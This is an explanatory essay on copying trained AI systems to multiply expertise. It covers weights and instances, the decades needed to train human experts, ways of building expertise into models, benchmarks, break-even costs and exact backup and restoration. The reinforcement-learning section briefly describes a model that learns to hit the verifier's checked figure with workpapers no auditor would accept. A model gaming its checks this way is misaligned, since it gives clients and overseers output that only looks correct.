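# Copying AI systems to multiply expertise: what it takes and how much capability it adds

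## What it means to copy an AI system, and why a second human expert takes twenty years

A trained AI system is a file on a computer. Anyone who has the file can copy it to several machines and have them all do skilled work at the same time, without training the system again. Human skill cannot be copied this way. When a tax lawyer retires, her firm loses her knowledge, and to replace her it must find someone who started school about two decades ago. Writers on AI discussed this difference long before any machine could do a lawyer's work, because it affects how fast a society can get more of a skill that is in short supply.

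Today these systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

### The file and what runs it

Suppose a company serves clients with a model skilled at American tax law. The model is a set of numbers called weights, a trillion or more of them in the largest models, which training adjusted in small steps until the model's answers came out right. The skill comes from how the weights work together, and no single weight represents a given deduction.

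The model reads and writes text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, so a client's 60,000 words of papers come to about 80,000 tokens. To answer a question, a computer runs the tokens through the weights, which gives a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Running a trained model this way is called inference. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the file that stores them is the same after a thousand clients as it was before the first.

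Each running session is an instance, or copy. The company might start one instance for a family bakery and another for a software firm. Both use the same weights but have different context, which is the text and other input an instance works from. The first instance might have the bakery's receipts, and the second the software firm's licensing agreements. The context disappears when the session ends unless somebody saves it.

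A tax practice needs an AI system that can work as an agent, using tools over many steps to look up rulings, run the figures, fill in the return and recheck a total that seems wrong. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and standing instructions is called the harness, and some of the skill a client sees depends on it. Without access to a database of rulings, the same weights will give worse advice, so a rival who obtained only the weights would have copied only part of the service.

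"Copying the tax model" can therefore mean putting the weights on another disk, starting a fresh instance from them, or duplicating an instance halfway through its work, context included. The last of these has no parallel in an office. It is as if a lawyer who had spent a week on the bakery's case could become two lawyers, both with that week's knowledge of the case and each free to try a different line of argument.

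### The argument for copying

The case for getting expertise by copying rests on four premises:

1. The skill sits in a file.
2. The file copies exactly and cheaply.
3. Many copies can run at once.
4. More copies achieve more.

These claims are not equally certain. It is close to a plain fact that digital files can be copied exactly. Whether the tax model's file contains what a good tax lawyer knows is a much more open question, and someone can doubt it while accepting that the model is a file. The number of copies that can run at once depends on computers, which cost money and which other people also want. A thousand copies can prepare a thousand returns, but it is far from obvious what the other 999 would add to the work on a single disputed return.

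The argument is older than language models. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined "uploads", software models of particular human brains, and asked what would happen when somebody offered to pay for a copy of an upload who practised contract law. The copy could earn a contract lawyer's wages at once, with no upbringing or professional training. If those wages were high enough, it might find life worth living even while paying off a loan for its own brain and body. Hanson concluded that a few willing uploads would be enough to push the wages of all contract lawyers down to about the lowest that any one of them would accept, and that a large share of the profession would end up as copies of one individual. He expected the economics to resemble those of software, with a large initial training cost that sellers recoup over many copies. He thought that copies of one mind might be at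 a disadvantage in creative trades because they think alike, though contract law might benefit from having many standardised workers.

It is easy to believe that an upload's file contains a skill, because the file is a model of a brain that already had it. A language model learns from text and exercises instead, so its owners have to test it to find out what it learned.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, extended the argument from uploads to AI that engineers build from scratch. The survey lists "copyability" and "transfer of skills" as separate advantages. Copyability means that a whole digital mind can be duplicated quickly, at no cost beyond the hardware to run it. Transfer of skills is more ambitious, because a mind that had mastered tax law could package that skill as a module and hand it to other minds. Copyability is worth little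 without enough hardware to run many minds, and skill modules require minds that are easy to understand and modify. The distinction is useful here because the company with the tax model can copy the whole file, including everything else the model learned, without knowing which weights matter for tax.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that software can fill all the available hardware with high-fidelity copies, whereas a new human being starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned. AI Impacts quotes the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) adds that an owner can delete an outdated digital mind and immediately replace it with a mature copy of the newest edition. If Congress rewrote the tax code, a company running copies of an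 AI tax expert would update one file and restart its instances, while every human practitioner in the country would have to study the changes separately.

Some people expect copying to have very large effects. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)*, which draws heavily on Hanson's book *Age of Em*, predicts unprecedented economic growth if human-like minds can be copied and sped up. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined Google with a million copies of its best engineers. He argued that because the training cost would be spread over so many copies, it would be worth training them far more deeply than any person, up to a doctorate in every relevant field. He wrote that another copy "costs pennies", which is fair for making the copy, but running it costs more, and Patel himself treats computing power as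 the limit on the whole scheme. He gave only 25% odds that his picture is roughly right.

All this leaves open why brains cannot be copied in the same way. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has an answer that turns on hardware. As Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains it, digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacture, and what their makers get in return is that different machines can run exactly the same model. The model outlives any one machine, and in that sense he calls it immortal. A learning machine could use far less power if it exploited the quirks of its own particular analog circuits. But then what it learned would work only on those circuits and would be lost with them. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation, and biology works that way. Knowledge can still pass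 from an old analog machine to a young one, if the young one learns to mimic the old one's outputs, but "education is a slow and painful process". (He adds that digital copies can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.)

If Hinton is right, training a human expert takes twenty years mainly because a teacher can't copy knowledge directly into a student's brain. Better teaching might take some years off, but no reform could make the process nearly as fast as copying a file.

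The fullest recent account of copying AI systems comes from Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI might develop from the level of a typical person to well beyond that of large groups of experts. It lists "lossless replication", which means copying the memory state as well as the program, among the things that digital intelligence can do and biological intelligence cannot. It compares the program to DNA and the memory state to a lifetime's experience; identical twins share only the DNA. An operator who can copy both can back up, restore or pause an instance, or start more instances when work comes in. One possibility the paper describes is close to the tax example: train a specialist, run as many instances as demand requires, and halt them afterwards without irretrievably losing anything. The paper also notes one possible advantage of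 biology, which is that analog computation could in principle use less energy.

### How long a person takes

People in the AI industry use twenty years as a round number. At a summit in India in February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered a question about his company's electricity use by saying that people also take energy to train, "like, 20 years of life" plus all the food they eat in that time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). Sotala wrote that it takes close to two or even three decades before a person does productive work, depending on the work.

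An American tax lawyer spends twenty years in education: thirteen at school from kindergarten on, four at college and three at law school. Many add a one-year master's degree in taxation, and all then work for some years under a senior colleague who checks their work. A general surgeon needs at least 26 years: thirteen of school, four of college, four of medical school and at least five of residency, when trainees operate under supervision. A surgeon who started kindergarten at five finishes at about 31. Further specialisation, in heart surgery for instance, takes more years.

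Half of the surgeon's time is general schooling that would serve any profession. The evidence on how people acquire skill suggests that, at least up to a point, the rest is mostly spent learning rather than getting credentials and waiting. In 1973 the psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess grandmaster needs at least ten years of practice and study, even though chess has no licensing board to prolong the training. Simon and his colleagues attributed the time to the amount a player has to learn. A master knows several hundred thousand patterns of pieces, and recognising one brings promising moves to mind, so even a grandmaster seldom considers more than a hundred moves before choosing. Hunting also has no exams to prolong the training, and the anthropologist John Bock, quoted in *The Expert Mind* (Ross, 2006), found that skill in tracking animals rises steadily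 from childhood and levels off only in the mid-thirties.

The best-known research in this field is a 1993 study by Anders Ericsson and two colleagues, who asked musicians to estimate how much they had practised in each year of their lives. The researchers counted deliberate practice, meaning structured exercises designed to improve performance. By the age of 20, the best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished group about 4,600. Ericsson and his colleagues concluded that the highest levels of performance seem to need "at least around 10 years of intense prior preparation" (quoted in Chang and Lane, 2018, *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience*). At twenty hours a week, 10,000 hours takes about ten years. The researchers also argued that practice could explain most of the difference between experts and everyone else, with little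 need to consider talent.

That stronger claim has not held up well. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies covering 11,135 people and found that practice explained 12% of the variance in performance. The share was 26% in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and under 1% in the professions. It was also smaller in studies with better measurements, falling from 20% where researchers interviewed people about their past practice to 5% where someone had kept a log. The amount of practice people need to reach a given level of skill also varies widely. Chess masters have taken from about 3,000 hours to more than 23,000, or about three to twenty-three years at twenty hours a week.

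These results are only limited evidence about how long it takes to train an expert, because they concern why some performers are better than others. If every surgeon in a sample has completed a five-year residency, then residency cannot explain the differences among them, even if they would all operate badly without it. The figure for the professions, the one relevant to lawyers and surgeons, also rests on just seven effect sizes and 321 people. Ericsson objected that the same group's later analysis of sports had left out studies in which individual training with a coach correlated with performance at 0.87 and 0.92. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, questioned whether Ericsson's view works as a testable theory at all, but neither side has identified people who become surgeons in a year.

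If anything, the wait for a new human expert is getting longer. In *Age and Great Invention*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2010) found that the age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors produced their notable work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. They also began producing major ideas some eight years later in life at the end of the century than at its beginning. Jones attributes this to the growing body of knowledge that each generation has to learn before it can contribute. Innovators don't make up for the late start by staying productive later in life, so their useful careers are shorter. People can also cope by specialising more narrowly and working in teams, but then each person knows less of the whole. Copying an AI system would change this, because a developer has to get the accumulated knowledge into the weights only once, rather than once per worker.

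### What papers leave out

Some of the twenty years is needed to learn things that no textbook contains. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently announced. Although the design had been published, Collins found no team that had got a laser to work from written sources alone. The successful teams had been in personal contact, often for a long time, with people who had a working laser, and advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

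Philosophers and sociologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Surgical residency exists largely to pass it on, as do the years a partner spends reviewing a junior lawyer's drafts. Even Hanson, whose uploads could read the books quickly, expected that they would have to learn most of a new job by watching and working with colleagues.

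Tacit knowledge both strengthens and weakens the case for copying. Copying the weights passes on whatever training put there, including skills that neither the developers nor the model could explain, whereas a master craftsman has no such way to pass skills on to an apprentice. But the model has to acquire the skill first. A model that learned tax law chiefly from statutes, rulings and textbooks is in a similar position to a laser team working from journal articles. If experienced practitioners know which arguments a particular tax office tends to accept but have never written this down, the model may well lack that knowledge, in which case every copy lacks it too. Developers can try to fill the gap by having the model practise on realistic cases and correcting its mistakes, which is roughly what the partner does for the junior lawyer.

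### Twenty years against minutes

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection carrying ten gigabits a second can copy in a little under half an hour. That is the time it takes to duplicate an existing expert, whereas the twenty years for a human is the time it takes to turn a small child into one. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of several hundred thousand, but a fair comparison needs four entries.

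| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Human | About 20 years for a tax lawyer, 26 for a general surgeon, given existing teachers and textbooks | The same again, with a different person and an uncertain result |
| Machine | A large and expensive training effort, using text that people took centuries to write | Minutes to copy the file, then the cost of a computer for as long as the copy works |

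Only the right-hand column favours copying so heavily. In the left-hand column, both the human and the AI need long preparation that uses a lot of resources, and both draw on what earlier generations worked out. Altman told his audience that training a human also took the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived. The AI depended on those people too, since it learned from what some of them wrote. He proposed leaving out training on both sides and comparing the energy that a person and a trained model each use to answer a question. That is reasonable for an argument about electricity use, but it omits what matters most for copying, which is that every new human expert has to be trained from the start.

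The twenty years in the human row are the time it takes to train one expert, not a limit on how many can train at once. A law school can teach two hundred students in the same three years it would need for one, and a country with a steady supply of students gets new surgeons every year. The delay becomes a problem when demand jumps. If American medical schools had doubled their intake in 2026, the first additional general surgeons would have finished residency in 2035. A firm that needs a second tax lawyer, however, rarely has to educate one from childhood. It usually hires one from a competitor, which adds no tax lawyers to the world, or retrains a lawyer from another field in perhaps a year or two. When many educated adults are available, adding a human expert therefore takes months or a few years, compared with minutes for copying an AI system. The human figure approaches the full twenty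 years only if a society wants many times more experts than it has people ready to train.

The uncertainty of the result is harder to avoid. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and leading chess players. Over time, the world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults are nearly 90% different people. Those who reached the very top had typically practised their own discipline less than those just below them, tried more disciplines early on and progressed more slowly at first. So schools and academies that select the strongest children for intensive training are mostly not picking the eventual best. Chess and sport differ from professions such as tax law, and the odds of reaching ordinary professional competence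 are surely better. Still, nobody who sets out to train a second outstanding surgeon knows whether they will succeed, whereas the owner of a model can test it before deciding whether to copy it.

Training a person has some advantages over copying a model. One is that people learn from far less text. Someone who read for two hours a day at 250 words a minute would read about 220 million words in twenty years, or some 290 million tokens. Developers now commonly train large models on more than ten trillion tokens, over thirty thousand times as many. The comparison is rough, because people also learn by looking, listening and handling things, and a trained model can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its context. But because people need so little text, they can become expert in fields where hardly any written material exists, which is where developers have the most trouble making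 the first machine expert. A second human expert has also had different teachers and cases from the first, which makes her second opinion more valuable.

The years spent training a human also produce an expert who keeps learning. A tax lawyer is better in her fifth year of practice than in her first, and she improved while working. The tax model's weights stay fixed while it serves clients. Suppose the instance handling the bakery's return learns from two rejected filings that the state tax office requires a schedule the instructions call optional. That discovery exists only in the instance's context. Unless the harness saves a note or the company trains the model again, the instance handling the next bakery's return will leave the schedule off.

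## Getting the expertise into a model the first time

A copy has the same gaps and skills as the original, so most of the difficulty in replicating expertise is in making one model worth copying. Engineers were working on that problem decades before language models existed.

### Rules from interviews

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tried to put expertise into computers by building expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained by interviewing specialists. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used about 450 rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. One rule was roughly that if the infection is in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is fairly good evidence that the bacteria belong to the group Bacteroides. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatments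 for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had proposed them. They rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the best human prescriber.

Anyone could copy such a program onto a tape and run it in another hospital, but getting the rules was slow. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down rules and ran them on past cases. The specialist objected to some of the results, and the two of them revised the rules. This could take years for one narrow subject, and specialists often could not say how they had reached a conclusion. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to promote expert systems, called acquiring knowledge the bottleneck of the whole field.

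Finished systems also needed constant maintenance. XCON, which chose the parts for customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and engineers were changing roughly half of them every year. An expert system also had no knowledge beyond its rules. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained in 1984 that MYCIN would prescribe only two weeks of an antibiotic for cholera, and that the patient would probably die before the two weeks were over.

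When a model learns from data, no one has to state the rules. It can learn from a specialist's demonstrations, their grading of someone else's attempts, or a textbook they wrote years ago.

### Pretraining

Nearly every current model starts with pretraining, a long stage in which it learns to predict text. A model that can do the calculation in a worked tax example can more easily predict the example's last line, so pretraining produces some skill as a by-product, without experts having to take part.

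Pretraining is slow and expensive. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about two months on 2,048 processors and cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Altman has said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. Pretraining covers every subject at once, so a developer who wants only the tax law cannot pay for that part alone.

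Pretraining works well for knowledge that many people have written about publicly. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that a ChatGPT model took under half an hour to do calculations that had taken the physicist Alex Lupsasca considerable time and effort. OpenAI had focused on coding and had not taught the model to work on complex physics problems, so the ability had come from the text it was trained on. The company then began hiring specialist academics to improve the model's mathematics and physics, starting with Lupsasca.

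Pretraining data covers tax practice less well. It contains little of the actual work because clients' papers and the returns accountants prepare from them are mostly confidential.

### Demonstrations

A developer can supply that work by paying experts to do it. The experts receive realistic requests and write the responses they would give a client. Further training on these examples, called fine-tuning, adjusts the weights so that the model imitates the experts' responses. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors and some 13,000 prompts. This stage of training took about 0.1% as much computation as pretraining.

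Most of the cost is the experts' time. If each demonstration takes a professional seven hours at $54 an hour, 1,000 demonstrations cost about $380,000. Fifty people could produce them in a month, and the training might then take hours or days.

Fine-tuning works well for procedure, format and tone, such as how to lay out a workpaper or word a letter to the tax office. It is less effective for judgement, because a finished return doesn't record the options the preparer rejected. A model trained only to imitate also seldom becomes better than the people it imitates.

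### Practice with a verifier

Reinforcement learning can make a model more skilled than the experts it learned from. The developer builds a practice environment, which for tax might contain client papers, tax software and an answer key. The model attempts the case many times. An automatic test, called a verifier, scores each attempt against the key, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Experts have to write the cases and keys, but the model can then practise without them on many machines at once.

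DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way, with no demonstrations, in an experiment published in January 2025. The model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. The training took roughly eight days and $200,000 of computing, not counting the cost of the pretrained model it started from. Developers now spend far more. xAI said in 2025 that it had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

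The method suits skills whose results a machine can check, such as proofs, programs and arithmetic. With a poor verifier, though, the model learns the wrong thing. If the verifier checks only the final tax due on a return, for example, the model may learn to reach the right figure with workpapers that no auditor would accept.

People disagree about how far this training carries over to work that is harder to check. An essay on continual learning from Pathways AI argues that a lot of effort to extend it has not yet produced huge gains, and that models that can solve open mathematical problems still show worse judgement than an intern in many parts of software engineering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports scores that partly support this view. Between the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, scores rose from 83% to 98% on a set of very hard mathematics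 problems, but only from 60.5% to 63.4% on a test of clinical work. However, the score more than doubled, from 18.1% to 41.4%, on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its professional tests. OpenAI mentions "targeted training for professional environments" but doesn't say which gains came from it.

### Instructions, files and tools

A firm that cannot train a model can still extend what the model does by giving it written instructions. An accounting firm, for example, might write down which schedules the state tax office wants, how partners like their letters, and what to check before filing. When a job calls for these instructions, the harness puts them into the model's context alongside its tools. In 2025, Anthropic introduced a standard format for folders of such instructions, called Agent Skills.

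An expert can write a file like this in a few days, and a correction takes effect the next time an instance opens the file. A 30,000-word manual is about 40,000 tokens. At the prices for GPT-6.2 Astra in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the first reading costs 32 cents, and each later one costs under 2 cents if the server has kept the results of the first.

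Even general advice can help. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave GPT-5 detailed instructions to convert its documents to images and check them before handing them in. It did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled over half its PDFs disappeared, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. About 64% of its PowerPoint files still had egregious formatting errors, down from 86%.

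Written instructions suit facts, procedures and preferences that somebody can put into words. Pathways AI notes that even careful, structured interviews usually fail to get most of an expert's tacit knowledge into text, the same difficulty that stalled expert systems. But people writing a skill file have an easier job than the builders of MYCIN had, because the model already has broad general knowledge. They can leave out anything a competent accountant would know.

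### What is still hard to teach

There is no answer key for whether a client should settle with the tax office or go to court. The outcome may take years to arrive and depends partly on luck, and nobody learns how the other choice would have turned out. Experts also disagree. When Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare two pieces of work, two professionals agreed on which was better only 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, which made it nearly as good as another expert, but a model trained on such judgments is learning from noisy grades. Developers can partly address this by having experts write a list of criteria for each case, though the list only covers considerations the experts thought to include.

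Local knowledge is hard for a different reason. It varies from one office to the next. Patwardhan and colleagues cut their task descriptions to 42% of the original length, leaving out hints such as where in the files to find a figure. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what was missing. A new human employee would struggle too, but would also ask colleagues and remember the answers. Training the original model for longer cannot supply facts recorded only in one client's files.

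Physical skill is harder still to get from text. A surgeon learns how much force a vessel wall will bear by touching many of them, and hardly anyone has recorded those sensations in a form a model can learn from. Practising surgery requires a robot, suitable tissue and real time, whereas practising algebra requires only a processor. Language models are improving at planning for robots, and Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 79 on a preliminary robotics test. But planning an incision is only a small part of making one. Each extra copy of a robot surgeon would also need its own robot.

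### Testing the original

The most direct way to find out whether a model is an expert is to mix its work with that of human experts and have other experts judge it blind, as MYCIN's evaluators did. GDPval does this on a large scale. Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks, each with a request, any files needed and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a legal document. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each taking an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the same occupation compared a model's product with a human's without being told which was which. A single comparison took over an hour.

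In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human on 47.6% of these tasks. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 did so on 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2, which uses longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but gives neither model's score.

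An 85% success rate on GDPval falls well short of doing 85% of a job. The tasks came with full instructions, and models could not ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out physical work and tasks that depended on extensive tacit knowledge, private data, specialised software or talking to other people.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests research ability with 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. Each answer, usually a number, is easy to check and hard to guess. One problem requires the solver to find a paper about black holes in five dimensions, rework its equations for four, and write a program that solves them and handles the points where they break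 down.

GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50 problems. The whole set cost $116.28, or $2.33 a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the three other models solved between 21 and 34. The graders initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but after checking with the experts who contributed the problems, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions. Without web access, Astra still solved 46, apparently because pretraining had put much of the physics literature into its weights. Each model had only one run, so a difference of a problem or two may be chance.

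Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist extends a known result by known methods. But a researcher first has to decide what is worth calculating, and in their experience current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when stuck. Agents also find unsolved problems much harder. In *OpenProblemBench* (2026), researchers in China gave models 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 14.0% as judged by four other models. That is extraordinary by human standards, since experts had left all 82 unsolved, but a research group that copied Astra would still find it much less reliable at making discoveries than at calculating.

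### Why exam scores mislead

GPT-6 Astra scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional assignments with several steps, according to OpenAI's announcement. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index because the leading models were already scoring close to the maximum. It added projects that would take a professional several weeks.

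An exam states the question and usually supplies every fact needed to answer it, but in a job, finding the question can be most of the work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files in total, including a photograph of a handwritten receipt. In one case, a woman who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, and GPT-6 Astra got this right. A good adviser would also have warned her that she would lose the break if the sale was delayed past August 2027. Astra left out this warning in all five attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 included it every time.

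Errors also add up when a task requires many correct decisions. A mark of 96% is excellent on an exam, where each question counts separately. But if a tax return requires 50 independent decisions and the preparer gets each one right 96% of the time, only 13% of returns will be entirely correct. At 99% per decision, 60% will be. Surge AI counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria experts wrote for the assignment, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time.

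Exams are a better predictor for people than for models. Someone who passes the bar exam has also spent years dealing with other people, noticing when something looks odd and asking for help, so the exam doesn't need to test those abilities. A model may have the knowledge without those abilities. It may also have seen similar questions in training, which is one reason Artificial Analysis now gives more weight to tests whose questions are private.

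Job tests disagree with one another too. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include assignments of several hours in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on them. But in *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) found that nearly every model scored exactly zero on the finance and legal tasks, and the best overall score was 12%. They had set out to make tasks that current models usually fail. Surge AI and Mercor sell training data and expert labour to AI developers, so they gain when tests expose gaps that more data or labour might fill. A tax firm can't tell from any of these percentages how often a model would serve its own clients well. It would learn more by giving the model last year's cases, with the files as they arrived, and having its partners mark the model's work and the staff's together without knowing which is which. That could take weeks of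 partners' time, but the firm has to do it only once for all the copies.

### When replication pays

Suppose that making the expert model costs a fixed amount F. Running it costs c for each expert-hour, meaning the amount of work a human expert does in an hour, and the human costs h. For N hours of work the model costs F + cN and the human costs hN. The two are equal when

N = F / (h − c)

and beyond that point replication is cheaper. If c is as large as h, it never pays.

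Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that their 220 tasks took an expert 404 minutes on average and cost $361 in wages, which makes h about $54. In the physics results, $2.33 bought roughly an eight-hour day of an expert's work, so c is probably about 30 cents. Somebody also has to check the output, and in the GDPval study an expert's review took 109 minutes and cost $86 per task, or about $13 for each hour of the original work. When the output isn't good enough, an expert has to do the task again. The table is based on an assumed F of $10 million, for specialising and testing an existing model, and an assumed working year of 2,000 hours.

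| What c includes | c | Hours to break even | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $0.30 | 186,000 | 93 |
| Running and checking | $13 | 244,000 | 122 |
| Running, checking and redoing 15% of tasks | $21 | 303,000 | 152 |
| Running, checking and redoing 61% of tasks | $46 | 1,250,000 | 625 |

The 15% corresponds to GPT-5.5's results on GDPval and the 61% to GPT-5's. The improvement in quality between those two models cuts the break-even point by three quarters, whereas free computing would hardly change any row. Before review, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper per task than a human expert, but if a firm spends $86 checking each task, the work can be at most about four times cheaper.

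F depends heavily on the route. With c at $21, a firm that spends $20,000 writing and testing a skill file for someone else's model recovers the money after about 600 hours, less than four months of one person's work. A developer who spent $1 billion training a model from scratch for a single profession would need 30 million hours, or a year's work by 15,000 people. Developers therefore train one general model and sell it to every profession.

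F may also recur. If changes in tax law or better rivals make the specialised model obsolete in two years, the company has to sell the 303,000 hours within that time, which means replacing about 76 full-time practitioners. Copies can easily supply that many hours, but the company still has to find enough clients to buy them.

Rare catastrophic mistakes could outweigh all of this. Patwardhan and colleagues left such mistakes out of their cost estimates, but other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing entries rated about 3% of those entries catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If a model makes one more $20,000 mistake per thousand hours than a human would, c rises by $20. With 15% of tasks redone, that increase would raise the break-even point from 303,000 hours to about 770,000.

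## Saving, copying and restoring a system exactly

A tax firm that has paid for a model good enough to copy will want to back it up first. Most of the backup is the weights, which take up two terabytes for a model with a trillion of them and fit on one large hard disk. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so sending the weights takes just under 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, about four and a half hours over an office line at a tenth of that speed, and 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit link inside a data centre. A thief with access to the weights could copy them just as quickly over the same connections.

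To confirm that the copy is exact, the computers at both ends calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the file. With a good checksum method, two different files will in practice never produce the same number. If the checksums differ, the sender resends the damaged piece. One wrong bit can matter a lot, depending on its position. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format in which eight bits set the number's scale. An error in the last bit changes a weight by less than 1%, which nobody would notice, but an error in the highest scale bit turns a weight of 0.01 into roughly 3 followed by 36 zeros, and the model would probably produce nonsense.

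### What to save besides the weights

For a restored system to behave as the original did, the firm has to save several other things too.

| Part | What it does | If it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the skill | There is no expert to restore |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Turn text into numbered tokens and mark who is speaking | The model receives garbled input |
| Numerical precision and serving software | Determine how the computer rounds and adds | Answers change slightly, and now and then badly |
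| Sampling settings | Control how the computer picks each token | Answers become erratic or repetitive |
| Harness | Supplies instructions, tools and a limit on reasoning | The model works less carefully or in the wrong style |
| Context | Holds the case so far | The instance starts the case again |
| Memory files | Keep notes between sessions | The instance repeats mistakes it had learned to avoid |
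| Tools and access rights | Let the instance look up rulings and file returns | It can advise but not act |

Apart from the weights, nearly all of this takes up little storage. A client's 80,000 tokens of papers come to less than half a megabyte of text. Access rights are awkward because, although the firm can copy the password to a database of rulings, the database's owner decides whether the password still works, how many copies of the system may log in at once and what the database will contain next year.

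The tokenizer is easy to overlook because it contains none of the system's skill. It is a fixed list that gives each token a number, and the weights work only with the list used in training. With a different list, token 5,012 might mean "Tuesday" instead of "deduction", and the restored system would be useless even if every weight were copied exactly.

Smaller mismatches do subtler damage. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes trying to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the free serving program vLLM. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls, while the developer's installation made 218. The main fault was in the chat template, the formatting that joins a conversation into one string of tokens. vLLM had left out the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation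 as plain text when it should have called a tool. The program also inserted stray code wherever an earlier message was empty, and it discarded some valid calls because their labels had a slightly unusual format. Repairs raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered, which Moonshot's service prevents with an extra component that vLLM lacked.

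Users of Moonshot AI's models had trouble reproducing the company's published scores. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a significant portion of these cases came from wrong sampling settings. The company now publishes a set of tests for anyone who hosts its models. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so checking a restored system can take much longer than copying it.

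Changes to the harness or the context can make a system worse even when the developer runs its own model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. It had also introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn after a session had been idle for an hour. The agent kept working but no longer had a record of why it had made its previous changes, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The third change was an instruction to keep answers short, which had shown no harm in weeks of internal testing before one evaluation showed that it lowered the score by 3%.

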